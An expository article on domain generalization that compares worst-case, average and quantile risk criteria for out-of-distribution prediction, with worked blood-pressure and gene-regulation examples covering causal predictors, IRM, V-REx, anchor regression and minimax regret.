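# Worst-case, average-case and quantile criteria for out-of-distribution prediction

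## Domains, risk and causal predictors

Out-of-distribution prediction means using a statistical model on data from a different source than the data it learned from. For example, a hospital might buy software built from other hospitals' records, or a wildlife group might set up a camera at a site where nobody has labelled any pictures yet. Machine-learning researchers call this problem domain generalization, and they call each source of data a domain, or sometimes an environment. The developer must choose a predictor using labelled data from some domains but none from the domain where it will be used. The best choice depends on which error the developer wants to minimize, and researchers have defended three options: the error in the worst domain that could turn up, the average error over domains, and the error that all but a few domains stay below.

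Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011) first stated the problem formally in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*. Their application was medical, and Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017) describe it in detail in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*. A flow cytometer records physical and chemical properties of single cells in a blood sample. Before a pathologist can use the recording to diagnose leukaemia, someone has to separate the lymphocytes from the other cells, usually by drawing lines on a series of scatter plots by hand. A program could learn to do this from laboratory archives of patients whose cells an expert has already sorted. But each patient is a separate domain, because every patient's cells follow a somewhat different distribution for biological and technical reasons, and none of a new patient's cells have been sorted.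 The task is feasible because virtually every cell type of interest tends to be high or low on most measured attributes, whoever the patient is.

Most later work has used images. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give a thought experiment about telling cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can score well in training by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Suppose that 80% of the cow pictures from one country show pasture and 90% of those from another do. The association between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but the difference in its strength suggests that it may not hold in a third. A developer who pools the two sets of pictures loses this information.

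### Risk in one domain and risk across domains

Formally, a domain is a joint distribution of the features X and the target Y. (Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, treat the two terms as synonyms.) Take a fixed predictor f and a loss, for instance the squared difference between the prediction and the truth. The risk of f in domain e is its expected loss there:

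R_e(f) = E[ loss(f(X), Y) ], where (X, Y) follows the distribution of domain e.

The predictor stays the same while its risk moves from one domain to the next.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the default way to train a model, pools the labelled examples from all the training domains and picks the predictor with the smallest average loss. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) weights every example equally in this average, so a hospital with 50,000 records gets 100 times the weight of a clinic with 500. Zhu and colleagues average within each domain first and then across domains, which gives the hospital and the clinic equal weight. The two averages are the same when all domains contribute the same number of examples, as in the example below.

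Under covariate shift, the distribution of X changes between domains while the distribution of Y given X stays the same. For example, a hospital may have older patients than the training hospitals, but the relation between a patient's features and the diagnosis is unchanged. Under concept shift, the distribution of Y given X changes. Zhu and colleagues give an example from language data, in which two annotators read the same sentence and only one marks it as offensive. If each annotator is a domain, no single rule based only on the sentence can be right for both.

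Inference about a new domain requires an assumption that relates it to the training domains. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the training and test domains are drawn independently from one probability distribution over domains, a two-stage model they credit to Baxter (1997, 2000). In medical imaging, for example, a hospital is drawn at random, and then patients are drawn from that hospital. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, call this distribution over domains a meta-distribution and write it Q. Q might describe the hospitals that could adopt a product, or the changes one hospital might make to its equipment.

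Given Q, the domain is random, so the risk of a fixed predictor is random too. The distribution of this risk is the predictor's risk distribution. Hospitals can differ from one another in thousands of respects, but a risk distribution is one-dimensional, so the risk distributions of any two predictors can be compared directly. This approach assumes that domains are independent draws from Q. Eastwood and colleagues concede that this is rarely true in practice, since hospitals share funders and service providers, and they suggest collecting training data from a random sample of the places where the system will run.

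Blanchard and colleagues let the predictor use the unlabelled features of the whole test sample as well as the case being predicted, because the overall pattern of a patient's cells carries information about how to sort them. Most later methods predict from the single case alone. Zhu and colleagues prove that extra information about the domain can never raise the lowest achievable average risk, and that it lowers that risk when the best rules for different domains make confidently different predictions. In their usual form, the worst-case, average and quantile criteria apply to a rule that the developer fixes in advance and that uses one case at a time.

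### Causes, effects and interventions

Much of the literature describes the differences between domains causally, mainly using structural causal models. A structural causal model has one assignment for each variable, which determines the variable from its direct causes, called its parents, and a noise term that is independent of the other noise terms. An intervention replaces one or more assignments and leaves the rest unchanged. In this view, each domain is the same model under a different intervention.

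Take a small medical case, invented for the purpose. Y is a patient's true blood pressure, X1 is the salt in the patient's diet, and X2 is the reading that a nurse takes with an inflatable cuff. All three are deviations from their averages, on scales that make one unit of salt add one unit of pressure:

X1 ← N1

Y ← X1 + N_Y

X2 ← Y + N2

N_Y stands for everything else that affects blood pressure, such as age and genes, and N2 is the cuff's measurement error. The arrows point from cause to effect, so eating less salt will lower a patient's pressure, but writing a lower number on the chart will not.

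Suppose one hospital buys cheaper cuffs, and people in another region eat less salt. The cuffs change the assignment of X2, and the diet changes the assignment of X1. Neither changes the assignment of true blood pressure, so among patients with a given salt intake, true blood pressure has the same distribution in both places as before.

The relation between Y and the cuff reading changes with the accuracy of the cuff. Let N1 have variance 1, N_Y variance 2 and the cuff error variance s². Then the average true pressure of patients with a given reading is 3/(3 + s²) times the reading. If s² is 1, patients who read 2 units above the average are truly 1.5 units above it. If s² is 10, they are only about 0.46 units above it, because most of the high reading is error. A change of diet also alters this relation, even if the cuffs stay the same, because diet contributes to the variance of blood pressure,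 which is the 3 in the formula. So the relation between Y and its effect depends on nearly everything in the model, while the relation between Y and its causes depends only on the assignment that produces Y.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, prove for linear models that if no intervention acts on Y, the distribution of Y given all its parents is the same in every domain. The proof is short. Without such an intervention, the equation for Y has the same coefficients in every domain, and its noise has the same distribution and stays independent of the parents. Economists and philosophers had the idea long before, under names such as autonomy and modularity.

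The conditions are easy to break. A drug that lowers blood pressure directly is an intervention on Y and changes the equation for Y. The set of parents must also be complete. Peters and colleagues show with a small graph that conditioning on only some of the direct causes, or on an indirect cause in place of a direct one, may not give an invariant relation. Hidden variables can also break the conditions. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021) point out in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* that if an unrecorded trait influences both a patient's diet and blood pressure, an intervention on diet can change the distribution of pressure given diet. The distribution of pressure given both diet and the trait stays fixed, but it is of little use to someone who cannot observe the trait.

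Real data sometimes fit the theory, as in the gene-knockout experiments that Peters and colleagues examine. The activity of the gene YMR321C varies clearly more in the domain where other genes were knocked out than in the domain of undisturbed measurements. Given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the two domains no longer differ significantly. This is compatible with YPL273W being a direct cause of YMR321C's activity, though failing to detect a difference does not establish that there is none.

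The causal predictor predicts Y from its parents alone, using the mechanism that generates Y. In the blood-pressure case it uses X1 and ignores the cuff reading X2. Arjovsky and colleagues use a similar model to show how a predictor that also relies on X2 can fail. Their cuff error has variance 1 in every domain, while N1 and N_Y share a variance of 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. The best regression on both features then puts a weight of 0.91 on X2 in the first domain and 0.95 in the second. Their set of possible test domains includes one where an intervention sets X2 to a million for every case, and there such a predictor is off by more than 900,000. The causal predictor's risk is unaffected by this intervention because it does not use X2. This invariance underlies the theorem that the causal predictor has the smallest worst-case risk when interventions on the other variables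 may be arbitrarily strong.

### An example with numbers

Eastwood and colleagues test their method on a synthetic example, the blood-pressure model with the variances already given. The first test case in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021), "regression from causes and effects", is a problem of the same kind. In the blood-pressure model, X1 has variance 1, N_Y has variance 2, and only the variance s² of the cuff error differs between domains. This is both covariate shift and concept shift, as defined above, because changing s² changes the spread of X2 and the distribution of Y given X1 and X2. The distribution of Y given X1 alone stays the same.

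Consider linear predictors, β1·X1 + β2·X2, with squared error as the loss. Writing X1 and X2 in terms of the noise terms gives a prediction error of

(β1 + β2 − 1)·N1 + (β2 − 1)·N_Y + β2·N2.

The noise terms are independent with mean zero, so the risk is the sum of the variances of the three pieces:

(β1 + β2 − 1)² + 2(β2 − 1)² + β2²·s².

Only the first piece contains β1, and setting β1 = 1 − β2 makes that piece vanish whatever s² may be. No sensible predictor does anything else. Write b for the weight on X2, so that the weight on X1 is 1 − b. The risk becomes

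R(b) = 2(1 − b)² + b²s².

With b = 0 this is the causal predictor. Its risk is 2 in every domain, which is the variance of the part of Y that X1 does not explain. If the variance of N_Y also differed between domains, its risk would vary too, but its coefficients would stay the same. With b = 1 the predictor repeats the cuff reading and has risk s².

If the developer knew s², they could minimise R(b) by setting its derivative to zero, which gives b = 2/(2 + s²) and a risk of 2s²/(2 + s²). This is the usual rule for averaging two measurements with independent errors: X1 and X2 are weighted in inverse proportion to their error variances, 2 and s². The cuff gets two thirds of the weight when s² = 1 and one sixth when s² = 10.

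The developer knows how s² tends to vary across hospitals but not its value for the new one. Eastwood and colleagues draw the standard deviation of the cuff error from a log-normal distribution with parameters 0 and 0.5. If 0.5 is the standard deviation of the logarithm, s² is log-normal with median 1 and log standard deviation 1. Its mean is 1.65, its 90% quantile is 3.60 and its 99% quantile is 10.24, so a few hospitals have much less accurate cuffs than most.

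Because R(b) is linear in s², its average over domains depends only on the mean of s². The predictor with the lowest average risk therefore has b = 2/(2 + 1.65), about 0.55, and its mean risk is about 0.90, less than half that of the causal predictor. With plenty of data from many domains, ERM would find the same predictor. The table compares the two predictors across hospitals, from those with good cuffs to those with bad ones. The last column gives the risk of a predictor tuned to each domain.

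| s² in the domain | Share of domains with a smaller s² | Risk of the causal predictor (b = 0) | Risk of the average-tuned predictor (b ≈ 0.55) | Lowest risk possible in that domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 10% | 2.00 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 1.00 | 50% | 2.00 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 1.65 | 69% | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3.60 | 90% | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| 5.30 | 95% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| 10.24 | 99% | 2.00 | 3.49 | 1.67 |

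The two predictors have equal risk at s² = 5.30. A predictor with weight b on the cuff has lower risk than the causal predictor exactly when s² is below 4/b − 2, so a smaller weight gives an advantage over a wider range of s², but a smaller one. The average-tuned predictor has lower risk than the causal predictor in about 95% of domains, often by a wide margin. In the remaining 5%, its risk averages about 3.0, compared with 2 for the causal predictor, and can be arbitrarily large because the log-normal distribution has no upper bound.

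Unlabelled data would also help here. The variance of X2 in a hospital is 3 + s², so a batch of cuff readings, without any true blood pressures, is enough to estimate s² and set the weight accordingly. A predictor that did this perfectly would have a mean risk of about 0.72, compared with at least 0.90 for any rule the developer must fix beforehand.

### Three objectives

The criteria differ only in how they reduce a predictor's risks across domains to one number. The developer then chooses the available predictor for which that number is lowest.

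| Criterion | What the developer minimises over f | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Average | E[R_e(f)], with e drawn from Q | the mean of the risk distribution |
| Worst case | max R_e(f), over every e in a stated set of domains | the largest risk in the set |
| Quantile at level α | the smallest t for which Pr(R_e(f) ≤ t) ≥ α, with e drawn from Q | the risk that a fraction α of domains do not exceed |

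The average-case and quantile criteria require the meta-distribution Q, or enough domains from it to estimate the average or quantile of the risk. For the quantile, this means estimating part of the risk distribution from the available training domains. The worst-case criterion requires the set of possible domains but not their probabilities. Christiansen and colleagues note that generalisation is impossible if the test distribution can be anything, so someone has to specify which interventions are possible and how strong they can be.

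In the blood-pressure example, the ranking of the two predictors depends on the criterion. The causal predictor's risk is 2 under all four criteria. The average-tuned predictor has a lower mean risk (0.90) and a lower 90% quantile (1.49), but a higher 99% quantile (3.49), and its worst-case risk is infinite if the set of domains includes every positive value of s².

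## The case for minimising the worst-case risk

If the variance of cuff errors has no upper limit, any non-zero weight on the cuff reading makes the worst-case risk infinite, so a developer who minimises that risk must choose the causal predictor. A theorem supports this choice more generally by extending the result to non-linear predictors and to any change in the other features. Minimising the worst-case risk also suits what developers know, since they can often list the parts of a system that might change, such as the cuffs or the diet, but can rarely say how likely each change is or how large it will be.

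### The minimax theorem

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues proved the theorem for squared loss in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015). They start from an invariant set S, which is a set of features such that Y given those features has the same distribution in every domain. The direct causes of Y form an invariant set if nobody intervenes on Y. The possible domains are all joint distributions (with densities) that keep the distribution of Y given S fixed. In the blood-pressure example, the cuffs may become noisier, read 40 units too high or stop working, and patients may eat more or less salt, as long as true pressure depends on salt in the same way.

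Let f_S be the predictor that returns the average of Y given the features in S. By the theorem, no continuous function of the features, including those outside S, has a smaller worst-case risk than f_S over this set of domains.

The proof takes any rival predictor f and any domain q in the set, and constructs a second domain p where f does at least as badly as f_S does in q. In p, the features in S and the target Y have the same joint distribution as in q. The remaining features keep their distribution from q but are independent of S and Y. Shuffling the cuff readings among the patients' charts would produce such a domain. The readings as a whole would be unchanged, but a doctor could learn nothing about a patient from the reading on their chart. Domain p belongs to the set because the relation between Y and S is the same as in q.

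For any fixed value of the shuffled features, the rival f is just some function of the features in S. No such function has a smaller expected squared error than the conditional average f_S. Averaging over the shuffled features gives

risk of f in p ≥ risk of f_S in p = risk of f_S in q.

The equality holds because f_S uses only the features in S, whose joint distribution with Y is the same in p and q. So whatever risk f_S has in one domain, f has at least that risk in some domain, and the worst-case risk of f is at least that of f_S.

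In the blood-pressure example, suppose the clerk shuffles the charts in a hospital where the readings have variance v. A linear predictor β1·X1 + β2·X2 then has risk

(1 − β1)² + 2 + β2²·v.

This risk is never below 2, which is the causal predictor's risk, and it equals 2 only if β1 = 1 and β2 = 0. The average-tuned predictor, whose weights are about 0.45 and 0.55, has a risk of 3.50 there if v = 4, which is the variance of the readings in a hospital with s² = 1.

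Christiansen and colleagues prove that a much smaller set of domains is enough. Write Y = f(X) + ξ, where f is the causal function and ξ is everything else that affects Y. For any predictor g and any domain e in which nobody has intervened on Y, the risk splits into three parts:

R_e(g) = E_e[(f(X) − g(X))²] + E[ξ²] + 2·E_e[ξ·(f(X) − g(X))].

The middle part is the same in every domain. The last part can be negative when some features carry information about ξ, as the cuff reading does because it contains N_Y, and a predictor can then have a lower risk than the causal function. But if an intervention makes the features independent of ξ, the last part is zero, and the risk of g in that domain is at least E[ξ²]. The causal function has a risk of exactly E[ξ²] in every domain, so one such domain is enough to make it minimax, whatever the other domains are. For linear predictors, Christiansen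 and colleagues add a second sufficient condition. If interventions can spread the features out without limit in every direction, the causal function is the only minimax solution, even if no single intervention removes the dependence on ξ.

### Conditions of the theorem

The theorem no longer applies when someone intervenes on Y, for instance with a drug that lowers blood pressure directly. If a new hospital's drug lowers true pressure by 2 units regardless of diet, the causal predictor's risk rises from 2 to 6. Y's effects are often the best evidence of such an intervention. Here the cuff reading reflects the drug's effect, so the average-tuned predictor has a risk of only 1.53 if s² = 1.

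Hidden causes are the other difficulty. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, use a small model that could describe genes. X and Y are the activities of two genes, H is the activity of a third gene that nobody measures, and A is 1 or −1 depending on the experimental batch:

X ← A + H + ε_X

Y ← X + 2H + ε_Y

H and the two ε terms are independent, each with variance 1. The causal coefficient of X is 1, but a regression of Y on X gives 1.67 because X is correlated with H. If a test domain replaces the batch term A with a fixed shift t, the causal predictor has risk 5 for every t, since its error is 2H + ε_Y. The regression has risk 3.22 + 0.44t², which is lower for small shifts and much higher for large ones. This agrees with the theorem, because the intervention acts on X.

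Suppose the shift t acts on H instead. The causal predictor's risk is then 5 + 4t² and the regression's is 3.22 + 1.78t², so the causal predictor is worse at every t, including zero. Rothenhäusler and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a similar model and warn that causal coefficients protect only against interventions on the features, not against arbitrary perturbations. Hidden variables also make the causal coefficient harder to find, because an ordinary regression does not return it. The developer then needs further assumptions or data, such as an instrument, which is a variable like A that moves X and affects Y only through X.

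Even without hidden variables, training data may not determine the causal function everywhere, for example when a test region has a saltier diet than any training region. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if the causal function could be any continuous function, no method can guarantee anything about predictions outside the range of the training features. A guarantee requires some restriction, such as linearity or a limit on how steep the function can be. For example, the slope might never exceed K, and the interventions might make the features independent of ξ and move them at most a distance d beyond the training range. If so, any predictor that matches the causal function on the training range has a worst-case risk within 4d²K² of the smallest possible.

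A developer can check whether the distribution of Y given S appears the same across the training domains, but no test on those domains can show that it will stay the same in the next one. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues doubt that anyone can say anything useful about an unseen domain without assuming this kind of invariance.

### Reasons for leaving out probabilities

Supporters of the worst-case criterion can point out that it needs no probabilities, whereas the average depends heavily on the part of the distribution that developers know least about. The average-tuned predictor is the best choice if the logarithm of s² has standard deviation 1. If the developer has misjudged this figure and it is really 2, the median of s² is still 1, so the typical hospital is unchanged, but the mean rises from 1.65 to 7.39. The average-tuned predictor then has a mean risk of 2.63, higher than the causal predictor's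 2.

For some shifts it is unclear what a probability would mean. For example, a manufacturer may bring out a new cuff next year, and there is no population of such events from which to estimate a frequency. Other shifts happen because people change their behaviour in response to the predictor, so they depend on which predictor the developer chooses.

Minimising the worst-case risk also takes account of who bears the errors. The average risk over hospitals can be low while patients at the hospital with the worst cuffs face large errors, but a bound on the worst-case risk covers them too.

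When the developer knows the meta-distribution, the average-risk minimiser is by definition at least as good on average as the causal predictor. But a developer with few training domains has only an estimate of that minimiser, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues give a case in which the estimate is worse. In their example, the target is Y = α·X_S + ε, where X_S are its causes. Another feature, Z = γY + η, is an effect of the target, and the coefficient γ is drawn afresh for each domain from a distribution with mean zero. They prove that pooled least squares then has an average test risk at least as high as the causal predictor's. Because γ has mean zero, the best fixed weight on Z is zero. But the values of γ in a few training domains will not average exactly zero, so the pooled regression gives Z some weight. The gap in risk shrinks as the number of training domains grows. If the mean of γ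 is not zero, the causal predictor still has the lower average risk once γ varies enough between domains.

### Training methods

The developer has training data from only a few of the possible domains, so a direct approach is to minimise the largest risk among those few. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) does this for neural networks by giving more weight during training to the domains with the highest current loss. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

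Minimising the largest training risk also protects against any mixture of the training domains, because the risk in a mixture is a weighted average of the training risks and can't exceed the largest of them. The risk can be higher than this in a domain more extreme than all the training domains. Suppose the developer has data from three hospitals with cuff error variances of 0.5, 1 and 2. Among predictors with weight b on the cuff and 1 − b on salt, ERM chooses b = 0.63. Group DRO chooses b = 0.5, the best weight for the hospital with variance 2, where the risk is highest. The largest training risk is then 1.0, but in a hospital with s² = 10.24, the 99% quantile, the risk is 3.06.

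Rojas-Carulla and colleagues look for a predictor that remains safe outside the training range. Their algorithm regresses Y on each subset of features and tests whether the errors have the same distribution in all training domains. Of the subsets that pass, it keeps the one with the lowest error on held-out data. They tested it on yeast, using 160 measurements of undisturbed cells and 1,479 of cells with a known gene deleted. For each target gene, they held out one deletion and predicted the target's activity after it. In 39 problems the deleted gene was a cause of the target, and a regression on the pooled training data predicted well. In 269 others the deleted gene was strongly correlated with the target but not a cause of it, and the pooled regression did badly. The invariant subset gave reasonable predictions in both groups, with fewer severe mistakes than pooling in the second. On a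 dataset of school results, the method performed about as well as pooling, which they attribute to small differences between the tasks.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, replaces the search over subsets with a condition on a learned representation of the data. The same final layer on top of the representation must be the best one in every training domain. In the three hospitals, the best weight on the cuff reading is 0.80 where s² is 0.5, 0.67 where it is 1, and 0.50 where it is 2, so a representation that includes the cuff reading does not meet the condition. A representation with salt alone does, because the best coefficient for salt is 1 in every hospital. Testing the full condition takes too much computation for a large network, so the practical version of IRM adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is large when rescaling the network's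 output would reduce the loss in some training domain.

Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx), from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, adds β times the variance of the training risks to the ordinary training loss, which is the mean risk. The idea is that if the risk rises from one training domain to the next, it will probably keep rising in more extreme ones, while a risk that is level across the training domains may stay level. In the example, the risk is a straight line in s² with slope b², so equal training risks require b = 0, which makes the risk the same for every s². The solution is b = 0.43 with β = 10, 0.25 with β = 100, and 0.13 with β = 1,000. Increasing β therefore moves the solution gradually from ERM to the causal predictor. V-REx appears later as a special form of quantile training.

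Invariance-based methods can only learn from differences between the training domains. If the three hospitals had bought the same cuffs, the methods would keep the cuff reading as a predictor. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues found in simulations that their algorithm usually retained an effect of the target when no training domain included an intervention on that effect. V-REx also penalises the causal predictor if the variance of N_Y differs between hospitals, because the predictor's risk then differs between training domains. The causal predictor still qualifies under IRM, because the best coefficient for salt is 1 whatever the noise variance.

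### Limiting the interventions

The main objection to the worst-case criterion is that it's too conservative. Rothenhäusler and colleagues support the causal approach in general, but they write that "perturbations are seldom arbitrarily large" and that exact invariance reduces accuracy on data like the training data. In the median hospital of the blood-pressure example, the causal predictor has a risk of 2 and the average-tuned predictor has a risk of 0.71. A developer who uses the causal predictor accepts a higher risk in nearly every hospital to guard against cuffs that may never exist.

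A natural answer is to keep the worst-case criterion and choose a more realistic set of domains. Suppose the developer is confident that s² is at most U. For any b, the risk is largest at s² = U, so the minimax predictor is the one tuned to that domain:

b = 2/(2 + U), with a worst-case risk of 2U/(2 + U).

| Assumed limit U on s² | Weight b on the cuff | Largest risk for s² up to U | Risk at s² = 1 | Risk at s² = 30 | Causal predictor is better when s² exceeds |
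|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 13.56 | 4.0 |
| 3.60 | 0.36 | 1.29 | 0.95 | 4.65 | 9.2 |
| 10.24 | 0.16 | 1.67 | 1.43 | 2.20 | 22.5 |
| none | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | – |

Christiansen and colleagues consider interventions on the features and prove that if a predictor's worst-case risk is no larger than the causal function's, the mean squared difference between the two predictions is at most 4 times the variance of ξ in every domain. This holds because each predictor's root-mean-square distance from Y is at most one standard deviation of ξ, so their distance from each other is at most two. In the example the bound is 8, and the actual mean squared difference between the minimax predictor and the causal function is 4/(2 + U) at s² = U, which is always below 2.

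Their next result concerns a developer who assumes the wrong set of domains. If the assumed set contains all the real domains, the minimax predictor's worst-case risk is no larger than the causal function's, even if the set is much too large. If some real domains lie outside the set, the minimax predictor can do worse than the causal function. In the example, the margin of error is 2U + 2 (last column of the table). A developer who assumes a limit of 3.60 would have to be wrong by a factor of about 2.5 before the causal predictor became the better choice.

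A developer can also define the set without a causal model, as a ball containing every distribution within a certain distance of the training distribution, under some measure of distance. Christiansen and colleagues note that researchers often choose these sets partly for mathematical convenience. Suppose a batch of cuffs reads 100 units too high. The resulting data are very far from the training data, but the causal predictor is unaffected. A ball large enough to contain this domain would also contain domains in which salt no longer affects blood pressure, and the developer would have to guard against those as well. By defining the set through interventions, the developer can allow large changes in one mechanism and none in another.

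#### Anchor regression

The developer set the limit U above. Rothenhäusler and colleagues designed anchor regression to take the directions and scale of the possible shifts from the training data instead. The method requires variables, called anchors and written A, that come from outside the system and create differences within the training data, such as the hospital, the season or the experimental batch. The developer needs the anchors only during training.

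Let r = Y − cX be the error of a linear predictor with coefficient c. Anchor regression splits r into the part that a linear regression on A can predict, written P_A r, and the rest. It then minimises

E[(r − P_A r)²] + γ·E[(P_A r)²].

If A is a set of hospital labels, P_A r is the average error in each hospital, so γ sets how heavily the method penalises predictors that are systematically too high in some hospitals and too low in others. At γ = 1 the two parts add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is least squares. At γ = 0 only differences within hospitals count. As γ goes to infinity, the method approaches two-stage least squares, the standard instrumental-variables method, which estimates the causal coefficient if A is a valid instrument.

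Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear causal model, this objective equals a worst-case risk. The domains considered shift the variables in the same directions as the anchors did during training, by up to √γ times the typical shift in the training data. With γ = 5, the predictor is minimax for shifts up to about 2.2 times the typical size.

In the gene model, where A is 1 or −1 and shifts only X, minimising the objective gives c = 1 + 2/(γ + 2). The table lists the risks in test domains where a fixed shift t replaces the batch term.

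| Predictor | Coefficient c | Risk at t = 0 | Risk at t = 1.8 | Risk at t = 2.24 (√5) | Risk at t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 (within batches) | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 8.00 | 19.00 |
| γ = 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 5.44 | 10.33 |
| γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 4.43 | 5.33 |
| γ → ∞ (causal) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

With γ = 5 the predictor loses some accuracy when nothing shifts, but has the lowest risk of the four for moderate shifts. The causal predictor becomes better only when t exceeds about 3.5. The guarantee doesn't require causal identification. If the anchors affect Y or the hidden variables directly, the causal coefficient may be impossible to recover, but the guarantee still holds for shifts of the kind that the anchors produced. Anchor regression can therefore protect against some shifts in H for which the causal coefficient fails.

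If X, Y and a single anchor are jointly normal, minimising the objective is the same as minimising a quantile of the risk across values of the anchor. The level of the quantile determines γ, which is 3.84 for the 95% quantile. So a developer who is willing to assume normality can choose the strength of the shifts by choosing a probability.

Anchor regression works only for shifts in averages. In the blood-pressure example, the hospitals differ in the variance of the cuff error, and the average error of every linear predictor is zero in every hospital. The penalty term is therefore also zero, and the method returns the ERM solution whatever the value of γ. A result from the measurement-error literature, recalled by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, does fit the example. If test domains add independent error to the features, up to a certain variance, the minimax predictor is ridge regression, which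 penalises the squares of the coefficients. For a training hospital with s² = 1, allowing s² to rise to U adds a penalty of (U − 1)·b² to the squared error. Christiansen and colleagues show that extending anchor regression to non-linear relations requires strong assumptions, because a new value of the anchor can move X by an amount that cannot be inferred from any training data.

### Regret in place of risk

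A limit on s² reduces the influence of implausible domains, but the minimax predictor is still the best one for the noisiest domain in the set. With s² between 0 and 10, it has b = 2/12, or about 0.17, which is the best weight for a hospital with s² = 10. Much of the risk in that hospital is unavoidable, since even a developer who knew s² would have a risk of 1.67 there. In a hospital with perfect cuffs, the lowest possible risk is 0.

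In *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, Agarwal and Zhang (2022) propose minimising the largest regret instead. A predictor's regret in a domain is its risk minus the lowest risk any allowed predictor could reach there. They illustrate the difference with two domains in which the task is to estimate a mean. In one, every observation is 0.1, and in the other, each observation is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The allowed estimates are 0.3 and 0.6, and the loss is squared error.

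| Estimate | Risk in the constant domain | Risk in the coin-flip domain | Largest risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The worst-case criterion selects 0.6 because that estimate is slightly better in the coin-flip domain, where both estimates have a high risk, even though it is much worse in the constant domain. Regret excludes the risk that neither estimate can avoid, so the regret criterion selects 0.3.

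The same calculation is possible for the cuffs. The risk is a quadratic function of b with its minimum at 2/(2 + s²), so the regret is

(2 + s²)·(b − 2/(2 + s²))².

For a fixed b, the risk is linear in s² and the lowest possible risk is a concave function of s². The regret is the difference between them, so it is convex in s² and is largest at one end of the range from 0 to 10. At s² = 0 the regret is 2(1 − b)², which falls as b rises towards 1. At s² = 10 it is 12(b − 1/6)², which rises with b once b is above 1/6. The larger of these two values is smallest when they are equal. Taking square roots gives 1 − b = √6·(b − 1/6), so b = 1/√6, or about 0.41, and the regret is about 0.70 at both ends.

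| s² | Causal (b = 0) | Minimax risk (b = 0.17) | Minimax regret (b = 0.41) | Lowest possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.39 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.42 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 3.60 | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 2.37 | 1.67 |

The minimax-regret predictor has a much lower risk than the causal predictor in ordinary hospitals, but a higher risk in the worst hospital, at 2.37. A developer who needs a firm limit on the risk itself would therefore not choose it.

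Another drawback of regret is that, unlike risk, it depends on which predictors are allowed, including those that nobody would use. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three predictors and two domains. The risks in the first domain are 0, 0.5 and slightly more than 0.5, and in the second they are 1, 0.9 and 0.4. The worst-case criterion selects the third predictor, which they consider arguably the right choice. Minimax regret selects the second. The first predictor has zero risk in the first domain, so the third has a regret of slightly more than 0.5 there, while the second's largest regret is 0.5. If the developer deletes the first predictor, which neither criterion selects, the lowest risk in that domain becomes 0.5, and minimax regret selects the third.

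Regret can be estimated from data. Agarwal and Zhang consider test domains that reweight the training data, so that no example is more than B times as likely in a test domain as in training. With n training examples, the worst-case regret of their method exceeds the smallest possible value by at most a term of order B/√n, or B/n for squared loss with a convex set of predictors. The limit B excludes domains with cases that never occur in the training data. Freni and colleagues prove a guarantee for unseen test distributions for a version of their random forests that minimises the largest regret.

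The choice of set matters as much for regret as for risk. With s² between 0 and U, the minimax-regret weight is √(2/(2 + U)), the square root of the minimax-risk weight. At U = 100, the regret weight is 0.14 and the risk weight is 0.02. Both tend to zero as U grows, and if s² has no upper limit, both criteria select the causal predictor.

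## The case for minimising the average risk

A company that sells blood-pressure software to 200 hospitals pays for the software's errors in all of them. If the hospitals are of similar size and the costs add up, the total cost is 200 times the average risk per hospital, so the company should choose the predictor with the lowest average risk. In the cuff example, this is the average-tuned predictor, which has an average risk of 0.90, compared with 2 for the causal predictor.

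Choosing the average-tuned predictor also becomes safer as the number of hospitals grows. In a single hospital, it has a 5% chance of higher risk than the causal predictor. Because risk is linear in s², its total risk over several hospitals is higher only if their mean s² is above 5.30. For ten hospitals drawn independently, the probability of that is well under 1%. But if all ten buy from one supplier and the supplier's new cuffs are bad, they are no safer than one hospital.

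### The original formulation

Blanchard and colleagues posed the problem in 2011 as minimising a rule's expected loss on a sample from a randomly drawn domain. The survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) places this average risk at the start of the theory of domain generalisation.

Reaching this target takes almost no assumptions about how domains differ, whereas the worst-case theorem needed a set of features whose relation to Y never changes. In the journal version of their work, Blanchard and colleagues prove that as the training domains and the examples in each increase in number, the average risk of their method approaches the lowest value possible for a rule with the same information, whatever the distribution over domains. That value may still be high. They point out that it is typically above the risk a developer could reach by tuning a predictor to each new domain (0.90 versus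 0.72 in the cuff example).

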